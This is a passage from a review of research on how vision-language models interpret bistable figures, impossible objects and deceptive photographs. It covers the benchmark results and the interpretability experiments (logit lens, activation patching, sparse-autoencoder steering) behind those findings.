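In all five LLaVA models, the duck was more probable when the duck-rabbit was upright, but rotating it slightly made the rabbit more probable. Depending on the model, the preference reversed at a clear angle in 37 to 44 of the 50 new pictures. It didn't reverse for pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side, so rotation alone doesn't make models switch animals. People's readings also reverse with rotation. Recall of a famous drawing can't explain the reversals in the new pictures.

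Drawing a small red circle near the rabbit's mouth made "rabbit" more probable in the LLaVA models, while a circle near the duck's beak favoured "duck". This pattern resembles a map of where people look when they see each animal. But the LLaVA models share an encoder that is known to respond to red circles, and the match was less clear in Qwen2-VL and InstructBLIP. Drawing a circle also changes the picture, unlike moving one's eyes.

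**Verbal cues.** Adding "It starts with 'r'" to the request made "rabbit" more probable, and hints such as "It's Easter" did so less strongly. The image limited this effect. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, first-letter cues raised the probability of the suggested animal to 0.23–0.43 on ambiguous pictures, but only to 0.03–0.05 on pictures that showed just the other animal. When the picture showed only a rabbit, the letter "d" shifted the model towards "deer", "dog" and "donkey" rather than "duck".

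This result qualifies Panagopoulou and colleagues' emphasis on language priors. In the models that Takatsuki and colleagues tested, hints could change which reading a model reported when the picture supported both, but could hardly produce a reading that the picture didn't support. However, the models don't seem to have used the hints as information. "Not Easter" did not reverse the shift towards rabbits, and "It doesn't start with 'd'" had little effect. Word association is a simpler explanation for the effect of at least some of the hints.

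### One animal or two

Takatsuki and colleagues used beam search to find several of the most probable continuations of an answer, then measured what share of their combined probability went to answers naming more than one animal. Near the angle where duck and rabbit were equally likely, this share was only about 10% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and even lower for the other LLaVA models. For the side-by-side pictures, it was at least 98%, so the models could evidently list two animals even after the singular opening "I see a".

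Takatsuki and colleagues compare this to human perception, in which only one reading enters awareness at a time. The parallel is loose, because people are limited in what they can see at one moment, not in what they can report. Someone who knows the duck-rabbit can call it "a duck or a rabbit" while seeing only the duck. The experiment measures reports, so it can't show that a model has only one reading available.

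A simpler explanation is that the models list only one animal because they count only one object. When the researchers asked how many objects were in the image, all five LLaVA models answered "1" for the duck-rabbit and the new pictures, with probabilities of 0.88 to 0.99. They answered "2" for the side-by-side pictures. A picture with one head contains one animal, so listing only one is reasonable even if it is unclear which animal it is.

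The raven-bear figure roughly fits this explanation. Its two animals occupy different regions of the design, so a viewer can more easily count them as two things.

| Model | Probability of "1" for the raven-bear | Share of probability on naming several animals |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.18 | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.35 | 43% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 45% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.84 | 0% |
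| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0% |

The two models with the highest probability of answering "1" when counting the objects never named both animals, while the other three often did. Among those three, a lower probability of "1" did not always go with naming both animals more often. The model with the lowest probability did so most often, but the one at 0.60 did so slightly more often than the one at 0.35. The comparison is also limited to five related models and one image. Takatsuki and colleagues then tested the link between counting and naming inside the models.

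They also told the models "There are two animals." LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B then assigned 37–56% of the probability to answers naming several animals for the new pictures, but Qwen2-VL, SmolVLM and IDEFICS2 barely changed. Some models therefore name one animal by default but can be prompted to name several.

### Captions that name neither reading

A request to list animals invites a model to choose. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, used the more neutral prompts "What is in this image?" and "Describe this image". He collected 40 captions for each of 83 ambiguous images from LLaVA-1.6-7B, or 3,320 in total, and had another language model classify them by the reading they named. He distinguishes three patterns:

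- **Default-dominant (38 images).** The captions mostly named one reading. The duck-rabbits were usually ducks.
- **Force-dominant (7 images).** At least 95% of captions named neither reading, but when Agate asked "Is this an X or a Y?", at least 70% of answers favoured one side. These included four pictures of the young-old woman and the spinning dancer, a silhouette that seems to turn in either direction.
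- **Force-balanced (3 images).** The captions again named neither reading, but the forced answers split almost evenly. All three were Necker cubes.

The other 35 images fall between these patterns, for instance because the captions divided more evenly between the two readings.

For the ten images in the last two patterns, a typical caption for a Necker cube was "a wireframe drawing of a cube", which is true and is what many people would write. This caption isn't an abstention, because nobody had asked about the viewpoint and the caption doesn't indicate that the viewpoint is ambiguous. Agate nevertheless describes the model as refusing to commit on these images until the question forced it to.

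Agate also concludes from the forced answers that the model had information about both readings all along, but those answers alone can't establish that. The question offered two options and no way to say "either", so a model that had detected neither reading would probably have picked one too. Panagopoulou and colleagues found preferences even for pictures reduced to a single colour, and Takatsuki and colleagues found that some models' answers to "Is it a bird or a rabbit?" depended on which animal came first. An even split on the Necker cube could mean that the two readings were equally strong or the model was guessing. Agate's separate analysis of the image encoder is better evidence that information about both readings was present.

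### What a comparison with people still lacks

None of these experiments captures the switching that makes ambiguous figures distinctive. When a person looks at the duck-rabbit for a minute, the animal they see changes. The models in these studies encode the picture once, and the resulting vectors stay the same while the model answers. Asking again may produce a different word, but Takatsuki and colleagues rightly decline to call this perceptual switching, because random sampling alone can cause it.

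Suppose a model answers "duck" with probability $p$ each time someone asks in a new conversation. The probability that two successive answers agree is then

$$p^2+(1-p)^2,$$

which is 0.5 when the readings are equally likely. Successive answers are independent, so the model can't show the persistence across pauses that people do. If the questions come in one conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input and it may repeat them, but then the persistence could come from the text and not from the picture. Takatsuki and colleagues propose turning the duck-rabbit gradually in one direction and then back, to see whether the reading changes at different angles each way. They also suggest testing models that can zoom in or crop the image for themselves, which would at least bring in new visual evidence over time.

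Both 2026 studies used small open models whose designs date from 2024 or earlier, partly because researchers need access to a model's probabilities and internal vectors. Evidence about stronger models is scarce. GPT-5 nano changed its answer from duck to rabbit when the researchers turned the new pictures, but they had selected the pictures for that effect. In 2024, Ullman tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro on ten figures, including the duck-rabbit, and the models often called altered figures illusions. A leading model of late 2026 would very likely recognise the duck-rabbit and name both animals, but it could do so from recall. Its answers to new Visual Anagrams, shown near the angle where people are split between the two readings, would be more informative.

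### What would count as a complete answer

In *What Do VLMs See?*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present AmbiBench, the largest benchmark in this area, which they built from 2,238 ambiguous images. The reference answer for a bistable image includes both readings, such as "duck; rabbit". The dataset's publisher, BLNL, lists nine categories in *AmbiBench Metadata*, including bistable, camouflaged, geometric, colour and motion images. Some questions are open-ended, while others ask about a marked region or the location of an object.

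Agate reports that InternVL3-2B, a small open model, scored 29% on AmbiBench, and 42% after Ma and colleagues strengthened selected parts of its attention mechanism. The benchmark covers much more than bistable images, so neither score measures how often the model names both readings of a duck-rabbit. For example, a model may fail on a camouflaged snake because it can't find the snake, which has little to do with choosing between two readings.

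The reference answer also omits the conjunction, which matters because "a duck *or* a rabbit" describes the duck-rabbit, while "a duck *and* a rabbit" describes the side-by-side picture. Takatsuki and colleagues' classification misses the same distinction, because it counts any answer that names both animals as a report of several animals. A model that explained the ambiguity correctly would therefore fall into the same category as one that wrongly reported two heads.

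For the duck-rabbit, a complete answer to "What is this?" gives both readings and makes clear that they share the same lines, as in "a drawing of one animal's head that you can see as a duck or a rabbit, with the duck's bill as the rabbit's ears". For the Necker cube, "a wireframe drawing of a cube" is a good start, but a complete answer adds that the drawing doesn't show which face is in front. In the raven-bear, however, the animals occupy separate regions, so "a raven and a bear" is a fair description.

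A sensible rule is for a model to include a second reading if ordinary viewers can find it without much help. It can't list every conceivable reading, since even a cloud can be seen as countless things. Under this rule, the right answer can depend on the angle of the image. If someone turns a duck-rabbit until almost everyone sees only a rabbit, "a rabbit" is enough, unless they ask what else it could be.

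## Impossible figures and deceptive photographs

The duck-rabbit has two correct readings, whereas an impossible figure has none and a deceptive photograph has one that most viewers miss at first. To answer questions about impossible figures or deceptive photographs, a model has to work out a three-dimensional scene from a flat picture, which it can't do just by comparing lengths or shades.

A camera loses information about depth. In the simplest description of one, an object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ makes an image of height

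$$h=\frac{fH}{Z},$$

where $f$ depends on the lens. An object twice as tall and twice as far away makes an image of the same height, so $h$ alone can't tell them apart. In a real scene, people get extra information from having two eyes and from moving their heads. A photograph offers neither, as Zhang and colleagues point out in *IllusionBench+*, so viewers have to rely on perspective, shadows and which object covers which.

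### Why the Penrose triangle cannot exist

The Penrose triangle, which Lionel and Roger Penrose described in 1958, is a drawing of three square beams that seem to meet at right angles at all three corners. If you cover any one corner, the rest shows an object that could be built. The drawing is therefore locally consistent, meaning that each part has a possible three-dimensional reading. Global consistency would require a single object that fits all the parts at once.

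The three beams of a Penrose triangle are drawn at right angles to one another, so they can't form a closed triangle. Starting at $(0,0,0)$ and going a distance $L$ along each beam in turn leads to $(L,0,0)$, $(L,L,0)$ and then $(L,L,L)$, which is $\sqrt{3}\,L$ from the start. But the two ends line up exactly for someone looking along the diagonal from $(L,L,L)$ to $(0,0,0)$, and people have built open frames that look like a Penrose triangle from one spot.

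Each corner of a Penrose triangle looks possible on its own, so a model can only work out that the figure is impossible by combining information from all three. Alternatively, it can recognise the drawing and recall that the Penrose triangle is impossible.

### Which of two drawings is impossible?

In *IllusionVQA*, Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues (2024) tried to leave out illusions that models had already learned. They collected more than 3,500 images from the web and removed those that GPT-4V could describe accurately and others that were unsuitable, leaving 374. They wrote multiple-choice questions in twelve categories. The largest category, impossible objects, includes Shepard's elephant. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in four of the categories and overall.

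| Category (questions) | GPT-4V | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o after four solved examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible objects (134) | 55.2 | 64.9 | 63.4 | 61.9 | 98.5 |
| Real scenes (64) | 57.8 | 54.7 | 64.1 | 57.8 | 98.4 |
| Size (46) | 58.7 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 93.5 | 63.0 |
| Colour (23) | 69.6 | 65.2 | 52.2 | 78.3 | 60.9 |
| All (435) | 58.9 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 91.0 |

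The four solved examples given to GPT-4o came from the four largest categories and included one size illusion, one impossible object and one real scene. Its score on size illusions doubled, perhaps because the example made clear that the question was about measured size. Its scores on impossible objects and real scenes fell slightly. One example can show a model what kind of answer to give, which may be enough for a classic size illusion, but it can't show what shape a different drawing has.

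The comparison with people is slightly unfair to the models. Shahgir and colleagues removed the images that GPT-4V handled well, so its scores are probably lower than they would be on impossible objects in general. The instructions for the three students who supplied the human answers also mentioned illusions and told them to choose how things truly are, while the models' instructions did neither. These differences could explain part of the gap on impossible objects, but they probably don't explain all of it, since it is more than 30 points.

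In a second task, Shahgir and colleagues placed two line drawings side by side and asked models whether the left, the right, both or neither was impossible. They made 1,000 such images from 40 impossible objects and 20 ordinary ones. Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4V scored 40%, and 49.7% with solved examples and written reasoning. Gemini Pro scored 43.5%, but dropped to 33.9% with the same help. Three people got all of a sample of 200 right.

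A model must judge both drawings correctly to get the answer right. If it judges each one correctly with probability $p$, and the two judgements are independent, it scores $p^2$. GPT-4V's 40% then corresponds to $p\approx0.63$ and its 49.7% to $p\approx0.70$. It was apparently only modestly better at judging single drawings than a coin toss, which would give 0.5.

As a control, the researchers showed the models pairs of sports cars and asked which car was a particular brand. GPT-4V and Gemini Pro scored 100%, so the side-by-side format was not the problem. The control is less informative about line drawings, because a model can identify a car from a few distinctive details without working out its shape. An easy question about the same drawings, such as how many beams each has, would have better tested whether the models could make out the lines.

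### Two views that don't fit together

Two images can also each look possible but be impossible as views of the same scene. Khangaonkar, Rad and Pirsiavash (*Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies*, 2026) showed models two views of the same computer-rendered room and asked which labelled object could not belong to both.

The researchers started with three views of each room and left the first unchanged. In the second, they erased an object, such as a chair, filled the gap with plausible background, and pasted in the same chair as it appeared in the third view. The camera's movement between the first two views could not explain the chair's new angle. They checked the results by hand and kept 615 image pairs, with up to 26 labelled objects in each.

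People found the object 84.8% of the time. The best model, GPT-5 with little reasoning, found it 34.2% of the time, and random guessing would score 7.9%. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5, which scored 31.4% at the medium setting and 30.2% at the high one.

A model might find the chair from traces of editing rather than from the geometry. To check this, the researchers ran two controls. In one, they pasted the original chair back into its own place, which leaves traces but no inconsistency. In the other, they left the second view unedited. In both, an answer counted as right if it named the object they would otherwise have replaced.

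| Model | Inconsistent object | Original pasted back | No editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 34.2% | 15.1% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium reasoning | 29.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.6% | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24.7% | 19.5% | 20.7% |

The traces alone made almost no difference. But the last column is well above 7.9%, so the models often picked the "right" object even when nothing was wrong with it. Khangaonkar and colleagues suspect that the models tend to pick the same sort of object as the researchers' selection rules did. Subtracting the last column leaves a gain of 20.5 points for GPT-5 and only 5.6 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Their scores look fairly close in the first column, but Qwen seems to have made little use of the inconsistency.

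Pasting the chair back into its own place doesn't reproduce every trace of editing, because a chair from another view may also have different lighting and a different outline. In one further control, the researchers also cut out and pasted back all the other objects, which should have confused a model that looked only for editing, but GPT-5 still scored 30.2%. In another, they enlarged the erased area around the inconsistent object until the damage was obvious, and GPT-5's score rose to 48.0%. So models can use such traces, but probably relied on them little in the main test.

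When two models failed on the same pair, they rarely chose the same wrong object. Errors on the Müller-Lyer lines, by contrast, mostly lean toward the textbook answer or the effect of the fins. The scattered errors here look more like failures to work out the room's layout than a shared false impression of it.

### Newer tests of things that shouldn't exist

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Believing?*, report that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 97.2% on geometric and spatial illusions, close to the human score of 98.8%. On "visual anomalies", which include six-fingered hands and impossible structures, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored only about 44%, while people scored 87.5%.

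The researchers also gave the questions to GPT-4 Turbo without the pictures. It scored 61.1% on the geometric illusions, about twice what random choice would give, so the answer can often be guessed from the wording. On the anomalies it scored 2.9%, far below the 28.5% expected from random choice, because the answer that seems likely from the text alone is nearly always wrong. A language prior that helps with the illusions and hurts with the anomalies may explain much of the difference between o4-mini's scores of 97.2% and 24.0% on them, regardless of what the model can see.

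The benchmark in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (November 2026) includes scenes that break the laws of physics, such as objects floating in mid-air. Models including GPT-4.1 did moderately well on these scenes. They did better on objects in the wrong setting, which they may detect simply because such objects rarely appear in those settings. A floating cup differs from a Penrose triangle because the cup has a definite shape and position, and only gravity rules it out. Neither benchmark separately tests drawings with no consistent shape, so neither replaces the 2024 results on joined drawings.

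### One photograph, step by step

Most photographs show a consistent scene, but a model can still judge that scene by the shapes in the flat image. *Tri-Bench* (Bendkhale, 2025) tested four models on triangles photographed with a level or tilted camera. Their answers agreed with the true layout about 69% of the time and with the shapes in the flat image about 72%. The difference is small, but it suggests the models didn't correct for the tilt, even though the prompt mentioned a square border they could have used to do so.

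A photograph in *IllusionBench+* shows a man standing with his mouth open next to a beer can that looks as big as he is.

1. **First impression.** The man is about to drink from an enormous can.
2. **Physical arrangement.** Someone else is holding an ordinary can close to the camera, and the man is standing far behind it.
3. **Deciding cue.** The can is in a hand. If the can were enormous, the hand would have to be enormous too, whereas a short distance to the camera explains the size of both.

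In an invented example, a 12 cm can held 0.6 m from the camera and a 1.8 m man standing 9 m away look equally tall because they have the same ratio of height to distance, $H/Z=0.2$. A 1.8 m can beside the man would also look the same height, but the hand holding it would have to be 15 times the normal size. A viewer can reject this second arrangement only by knowing how big hands are, so interpreting a deceptive photograph correctly takes general knowledge as well as geometry.

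Only some of the questions about this photograph test whether a model notices the trick. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the man is drinking from the can, which tests this, but they also ask what he is wearing, which a model can answer without noticing the trick. They then ask what causes the illusion, and the options are that the can is closer to the camera, that the man is a giant, that someone altered the can digitally, or that the sky is artificially coloured. Anyone who has read about forced perspective could choose the first without seeing the picture.

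This helps to explain why GPT-4o did much better on *IllusionBench+* than on the real scenes in IllusionVQA, where it scored 64.1%. GPT-4o correctly answered 80.8% of the true-or-false questions and 76.2% of the multiple-choice questions about the newer benchmark's 597 real-scene images. IllusionBench+ also has easier questions, and it didn't filter out images that GPT-4V could describe.

| *IllusionBench+* images | GPT-4o, true or false | People, true or false | GPT-4o, multiple choice | People, multiple choice |
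|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real scenes with an illusion | 80.8% | 90.0% | 76.2% | 87.1% |
| Images without an illusion | 85.3% | 97.9% | 82.6% | 92.8% |

GPT-4o was 9 to 11 points behind people on the deceptive scenes and 10 to 13 points behind on images without an illusion. The illusions lowered scores for both but didn't clearly widen the gap. These results show that GPT-4o was worse than people at answering questions about pictures, but not that it was especially easy to deceive. The human figures come from two people, so small differences between the rows mean little.

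### IllusionReasoning: 650 photographs

The most detailed results on deceptive photographs come from *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026). Its benchmark, IllusionReasoning, contains more than 3,000 questions about 650 unedited photographs, collected using the search phrase "optical illusions in the real world". Roughly two fifths are yes/no questions about whether an object is present or has some property. Another two fifths ask for a description, and the rest ask why the photograph misleads people.

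They sorted the photographs by five causes of misreading. The scores below are for thinking mode switched off.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | Shape or overlap makes one object look incomplete or joined to something else | 57.14% | 50.73% |
| Colour and background | An object blends into what is behind it or seems to have other properties | 57.81% | 55.39% |
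| Space | Distance or arrangement distorts size, position or depth | 58.57% | 60.69% |
| Light and shadow | Shadows, reflections or refraction change how an object looks | 66.18% | 59.88% |
| Association | An object resembles something familiar | 67.85% | 69.03% |
| Average | | 61.39% | 59.22% |

The best open model, Qwen3.5-397B, was not far behind, with an average of 57.28%. Larger models did not always score higher, as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 51.47% and the 241-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 scored 47.49%.

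The averages combine questions with very different odds of guessing right. A coin toss would get about half of the yes/no questions right, but guessing rarely helps with descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.27% on the yes/no questions and 54.87% on descriptions. The description score is probably the better measure of how often it interpreted the scene correctly.

In one yes/no question, Zhao and colleagues showed models an image of a van with a grey convertible painted on its side and asked whether there was a real convertible in the scene. They report that even the most advanced models struggled to answer correctly. These models recognise cars easily, but to tell that this one is a picture on a flat surface, they have to notice details that don't fit a solid object standing in front of the van.

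**Thinking mode.** Thinking raised scores on descriptions and on explanations of the illusion for all seven models compared. Its effect on yes/no questions varied.

| Model | Yes/no, off → on | Description, off → on | Explanation, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.27% → 67.83% | 54.87% → 56.32% | 65.60% → 68.96% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.49% → 68.22% | 51.54% → 54.27% | 62.72% → 66.88% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.98% → 64.65% | 45.47% → 48.03% | 57.28% → 61.76% |
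| Qwen3.6-35B | 62.79% → 59.15% | 43.59% → 45.90% | 50.08% → 59.20% |

In one example, Qwen3.6 in thinking mode constructed a sophisticated but wrong explanation and then answered incorrectly. The researchers conclude that too much thinking can harm performance on simple tasks. They report the same effect in a test that told models both what people see and what is really there, then asked them to choose two of the five causes. On that test, the three closed models improved with thinking and the four open ones got worse, so the conclusion doesn't hold for models in general. GPT-5.5 scored 75.17% without thinking, but a model apparently got credit if either choice matched the annotators' single cause, and two random choices would include it 40% of the time.

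Zhao and colleagues also asked the models simply to describe each photograph, and sorted the descriptions by whether they matched the human first impression, matched the physical scene, or did not clearly match either. Roughly 30% to 60% of descriptions, depending on the model, did not clearly match either. Most of these ignored the part of the picture that creates the illusion and made safe statements about less important things. The researchers suggest that such answers pass as correct if training penalises only false statements. They propose asking models directly about the central content.

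But not all of the answers in this group were evasive. In the researchers' example, the model mentions two possibilities, and they counted the answer as neutral because it favoured neither. A good description of a deceptive photograph might well mention both, as in "it looks like a parked convertible, but it's painted on the van". Such an answer is more informative than one that gives only the physical fact. The published percentages don't separate answers that mention both from those that omit the convertible altogether.

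### When a misreading leads to an action

A mug full of milk can look like an upside-down mug, because the white surface resembles its base. If a model controlling a robot is asked to put a straw in the mug and turns it over first, the milk spills. *Beyond What Meets the Eye* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, August 2026) uses this example to introduce a benchmark of 904 photographs that tests whether models can both answer questions and plan actions.

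On open-ended questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 83.96%, Claude Opus 4.7 68.36% and GPT-5.5 49.78%. On 107 planning tasks, they scored 63.55%, 39.25% and 43.93% respectively. Planning was harder for most models, partly because a plan needs several correct steps. GPT-5.5 also scored higher than Claude on planning, so a model's answers to questions are an unreliable guide to how well it would act in the same scene.

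The researchers found that models had the most trouble with unusual camera angles and the least with unclear boundaries between objects. But in IllusionReasoning, models did worst on morphology, which also concerns where one object ends and another begins. Each group devised its own categories and chose its own photographs, so it is too early to say which cause of misreading is hardest for models.

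### Who decides what a found photograph shows?

The correct answer is harder to establish for a deceptive photograph than for a drawing of two lines whose lengths are known, because the benchmark builders weren't there when the photograph was taken. Zhao and colleagues started with the information supplied with each image about what the uploader first saw and what the scene really contained. Three annotators reported their own first impressions and checked the stated facts, and the researchers kept only images for which the annotators' impressions matched the uploader's.

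This works for the painted van because the evidence is in the picture, but it can't work for an image that fits more than one scene, like the view into the empty Ames room. The researchers dropped ambiguous questions, so the "physical fact" in these benchmarks is a reading that people agree on after a second look. Edited images are also a problem, since a man who seems to hover may be the result of a well-placed shadow or of image-editing software. Shahgir and colleagues discarded some web images because they couldn't tell whether someone had altered them.

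Using real photographs also doesn't rule out recall. Zhao and colleagues chose them to avoid famous figures and kept the overlap with IllusionVQA below 3% and with *IllusionBench+* below 10%. But they found the photographs with a search engine, so some may have been in the models' training data, along with captions that explain the trick. Recall would raise scores, so it can't explain why they are low, but it makes the correct answers harder to interpret. A second photograph of the same van, with a real convertible parked beside it, would test for recall in the way that altered versions of the Müller-Lyer illusion do.

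Other models graded many of the answers. In IllusionReasoning, GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer, which didn't require understanding the photograph, and agreed with human graders in 99% of 200 sampled cases. Grading was generous on "why" questions, though, since an answer with several explanations counted as right if one of them matched. If thinking mode leads models to list more explanations, some of its benefit on these questions could come from this rule.

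Yang and colleagues relied much more on one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It drafted the facts and questions, which people then corrected, and it graded the open-ended answers and the plans. The researchers found it more than 93% accurate as a grader. Still, a Gemini model beat GPT-5.5 by 34 points on the open-ended questions. In IllusionReasoning, where people wrote the questions and GPT-4o graded the answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.5 by only about 2 points. This doesn't establish a bias, because the two comparisons used different Gemini models and different questions, but it is a good reason not to attribute the 34-point gap to vision alone.

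IllusionReasoning also has no human score, so we don't know how far 61.39% is below human performance on these questions. People would do badly on many of them at a glance, because the researchers selected photographs that had misled their annotators. With more time, they would probably do much better. The students who scored 98.4% on real scenes in IllusionVQA averaged about 15 seconds per question across the whole test. A useful human baseline would report accuracy both at a glance and with more time.

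### A second subject hidden in the scene

Researchers who generate their own images know what is in them. For *Illusory VQA*, Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make scenes whose light and dark areas form a second subject, such as a landscape that also looks like a rabbit. As with a deceptive photograph, the question is about the less obvious reading, though finding the rabbit doesn't require judging depth. People could usually name the hidden subject when asked.

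| Hidden subject | GPT-4o, subject shown plainly | GPT-4o, subject hidden | GPT-4o, hidden and blurred | People, subject hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 100% | 34.9% | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| Digit | 89.9% | 37.5% | 68.0% | 96.7% |
| Clothing | 67.1% | 16.7% | 48.7% | 74.6% |

Random guessing among ten possible subjects and a "no illusion" option would score about 9%. Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision did worse than GPT-4o on all three sets and scored only 11.1% on clothing. The plain images are a matched control, though GPT-4o's score on plain digits covers just 22% of the images.

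Telling a model what to look for may not be enough. *SemVink* (2025) hid text in generated scenes in a similar way, and o4-mini couldn't recognise the text even when the prompt contained the correct answer. Blurring the image and removing its colour raised GPT-4o's accuracy on hidden animals by 49 points. Neither change adds information, so the sharp images that GPT-4o got wrong must already have contained what it needed to identify the animals.

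## Where inside the model the answer is settled

Blurring a picture let GPT-4o name hidden animals that it had missed in the sharp version. Either its image encoder had failed to pass on the shapes, or the language model had received them and not used them. Nobody outside OpenAI can look inside GPT-4o to find out which, but researchers can look inside open models and change their internal vectors as they run. They have done this with ambiguous figures, to find out what happened to the reading that the model didn't report, and with pictures that contradict what the model has learned, such as a blue strawberry.

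### From image tokens to one word

Inside the language model, the vectors for the image tokens and the question pass through a stack of layers (32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). Each layer adds to every vector from two sources. *Attention heads* bring in information from other positions, for example from the image tokens to the last word of the question. An *MLP block*, a small network, then works on each position separately. Let $h^{(0)}$ be the starting vector at the last position, and let $a^{(\ell)}$ and $m^{(\ell)}$ be what the heads and the MLP block of layer $\ell$ add to it. After $L$ layers, the vector is

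$$h^{(L)}=h^{(0)}+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a^{(\ell)}+m^{(\ell)}\right).$$

From this vector the model computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, called the word's *logit*, $z$. Differences between logits set the odds:

$$\frac{p(\text{bird})}{p(\text{rabbit})}=e^{\,z_{\text{bird}}-z_{\text{rabbit}}}.$$

Because the final vector is a sum, *direct logit attribution* can measure how much each layer contributed directly to a word's logit. When Takatsuki and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B and duck-rabbit pictures, the logits for "bird" and "rabbit" both rose sharply from about layer 20 and competed until the last layer. Between layers 20 and 26, most of the heads' contribution came from image tokens. The heads that most favoured "bird" gave weight to different parts of the drawing from those that most favoured "rabbit". The method doesn't count the work of layers that only prepare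 information for later ones, so it may understate the role of early layers.

### Duck evidence and rabbit evidence

The *logit lens* treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it were the final one and lists the words it would make most likely. Takatsuki and colleagues used it on the image tokens, labelling a token "bird" or "rabbit" if that word's probability exceeded 0.1 at any layer. The labelled tokens lay roughly where the heads described above had given weight. When the researchers replaced these tokens' vectors with zeros (*ablation*), the probability of the corresponding word fell almost to zero. The language model had therefore received evidence for both animals, in different image tokens, and its answer depended on that evidence.

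Changes to the picture seem to affect the model's preference through the same tokens, although the evidence for this is only a correlation. When the researchers turned the drawing by up to 5° or moved a red circle across it, the numbers of "bird" and "rabbit" tokens changed, and the difference between them broadly followed the model's preference.

Takatsuki and colleagues studied verbal hints with *activation patching*, in which researchers run a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, save some vectors from one run, and insert them at the same place in the other. If the answer moves towards that of the run the vectors came from, those vectors carry information about the difference. The team inserted vectors from a run with the useless hint "It starts with 'x'" into runs with a helpful hint, such as "It starts with 'r'". Information from the hint reached the last position mainly in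 layers 15 to 20.

Most of the hint's effect came from text processing. The researchers had expected the hint to change which parts of the picture the model uses. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a *query* vector, from the position receiving information, with a *key* vector from each position that could supply it. A hint about rabbits might therefore change the queries so that "rabbit" tokens get more weight. But patching only the queries used on image tokens accounted for about 3% of the effect.

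This fits the idea that the hints worked largely by word association. It may also explain why they worked so much better on ambiguous pictures. Suppose a hint adds 2 to the logit for "rabbit", which multiplies the odds of "rabbit" against "duck" by $e^2\approx7.4$. If the odds were even, "rabbit" becomes about seven times as probable as "duck". If the picture shows only a duck and the odds were 1 to 1,000, they rise to about 7 to 1,000, and the model still answers "duck".

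Patching also gave some evidence that naming one animal is linked to counting one object. The researchers took image tokens from a picture of a duck and a rabbit side by side and inserted them, one at a time, into the model's run on an ambiguous picture. A few tokens made "2" much more probable relative to "1" as the number of objects, and also made "and" much more probable relative to a full stop after the first animal. Most of these tokens were not labelled "bird" or "rabbit". So counting the objects and listing the animals depend partly on the same image tokens, but this doesn't show that the count determines the list.

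### Both readings in the image encoder

Agate looked one step earlier, at the output of the image encoder in LLaVA-1.6-7B. The encoder produces a vector for each patch of the image, and the individual numbers in a vector rarely correspond to anything a person could name. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries, called features, are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. Agate's dictionary had 65,536 features, of which up to 32 could be active for any one patch.

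For each figure, he selected the 15 features per reading that best separated unambiguous pictures of the two readings, such as plain ducks and plain rabbits. He counted a reading as active in an ambiguous image if its features were more active there than in the median picture of the other reading. Both readings were active in 50 of 69 images.

| Figure | Images with both readings active |
|---|---|
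| Duck-rabbit | 12 of 12 |
| Necker cube | 13 of 14 |
| Young-old woman | 7 of 8 |
| Hidden face | 10 of 15 |
| Faces-vase | 7 of 16 |
| Schröder stairs (seen from above or below) | 1 of 4 |

The threshold is low, however, because by definition up to half of all plain duck pictures have rabbit features above the median for duck pictures. An encoder that detected only the duck would therefore count as having both readings active up to half the time. The duck-rabbits and Necker cubes are far above that level, but the faces-vase is not. Agate also notes that he did not compare the results with a baseline of randomly chosen features.

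*Steering* means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal vectors to change its output in a chosen way. Agate added the average direction of the 15 rabbit features to the encoder's output, trying several strengths and rejecting any that made the captions much less fluent. Before steering, 11 of the 12 duck-rabbit captions named a duck; with steering, 4 named a rabbit. For the seven young-old woman images, no steered caption named either reading. The captions did change, and one mentioned an exaggerated eyelash and a flowing hair accessory.

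Agate concludes that the encoder represents both readings and that the language model selects one. His duck-rabbit results are compatible with this, but the model may caption the figure as a duck because the encoder's evidence for that reading is stronger. Steering the encoder did change some of the captions. The young-old woman is weak evidence for a bottleneck in the language model, because "a woman's face" fits both readings and nobody had asked about her age. The samples are also so small that, if steering worked equally well on both figures, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance of all four successes being duck-rabbits.

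Ma and colleagues improved InternVL3-2B's score on AmbiBench by intervening on attention heads. According to Agate, they amplified what they call "perceptual-switch heads". Amplifying heads adds no information about the picture, so the model had probably been underusing information it already had. But a better score on such a mixed benchmark doesn't establish that these heads switch between two readings of one figure.

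### When the picture overrides stored knowledge

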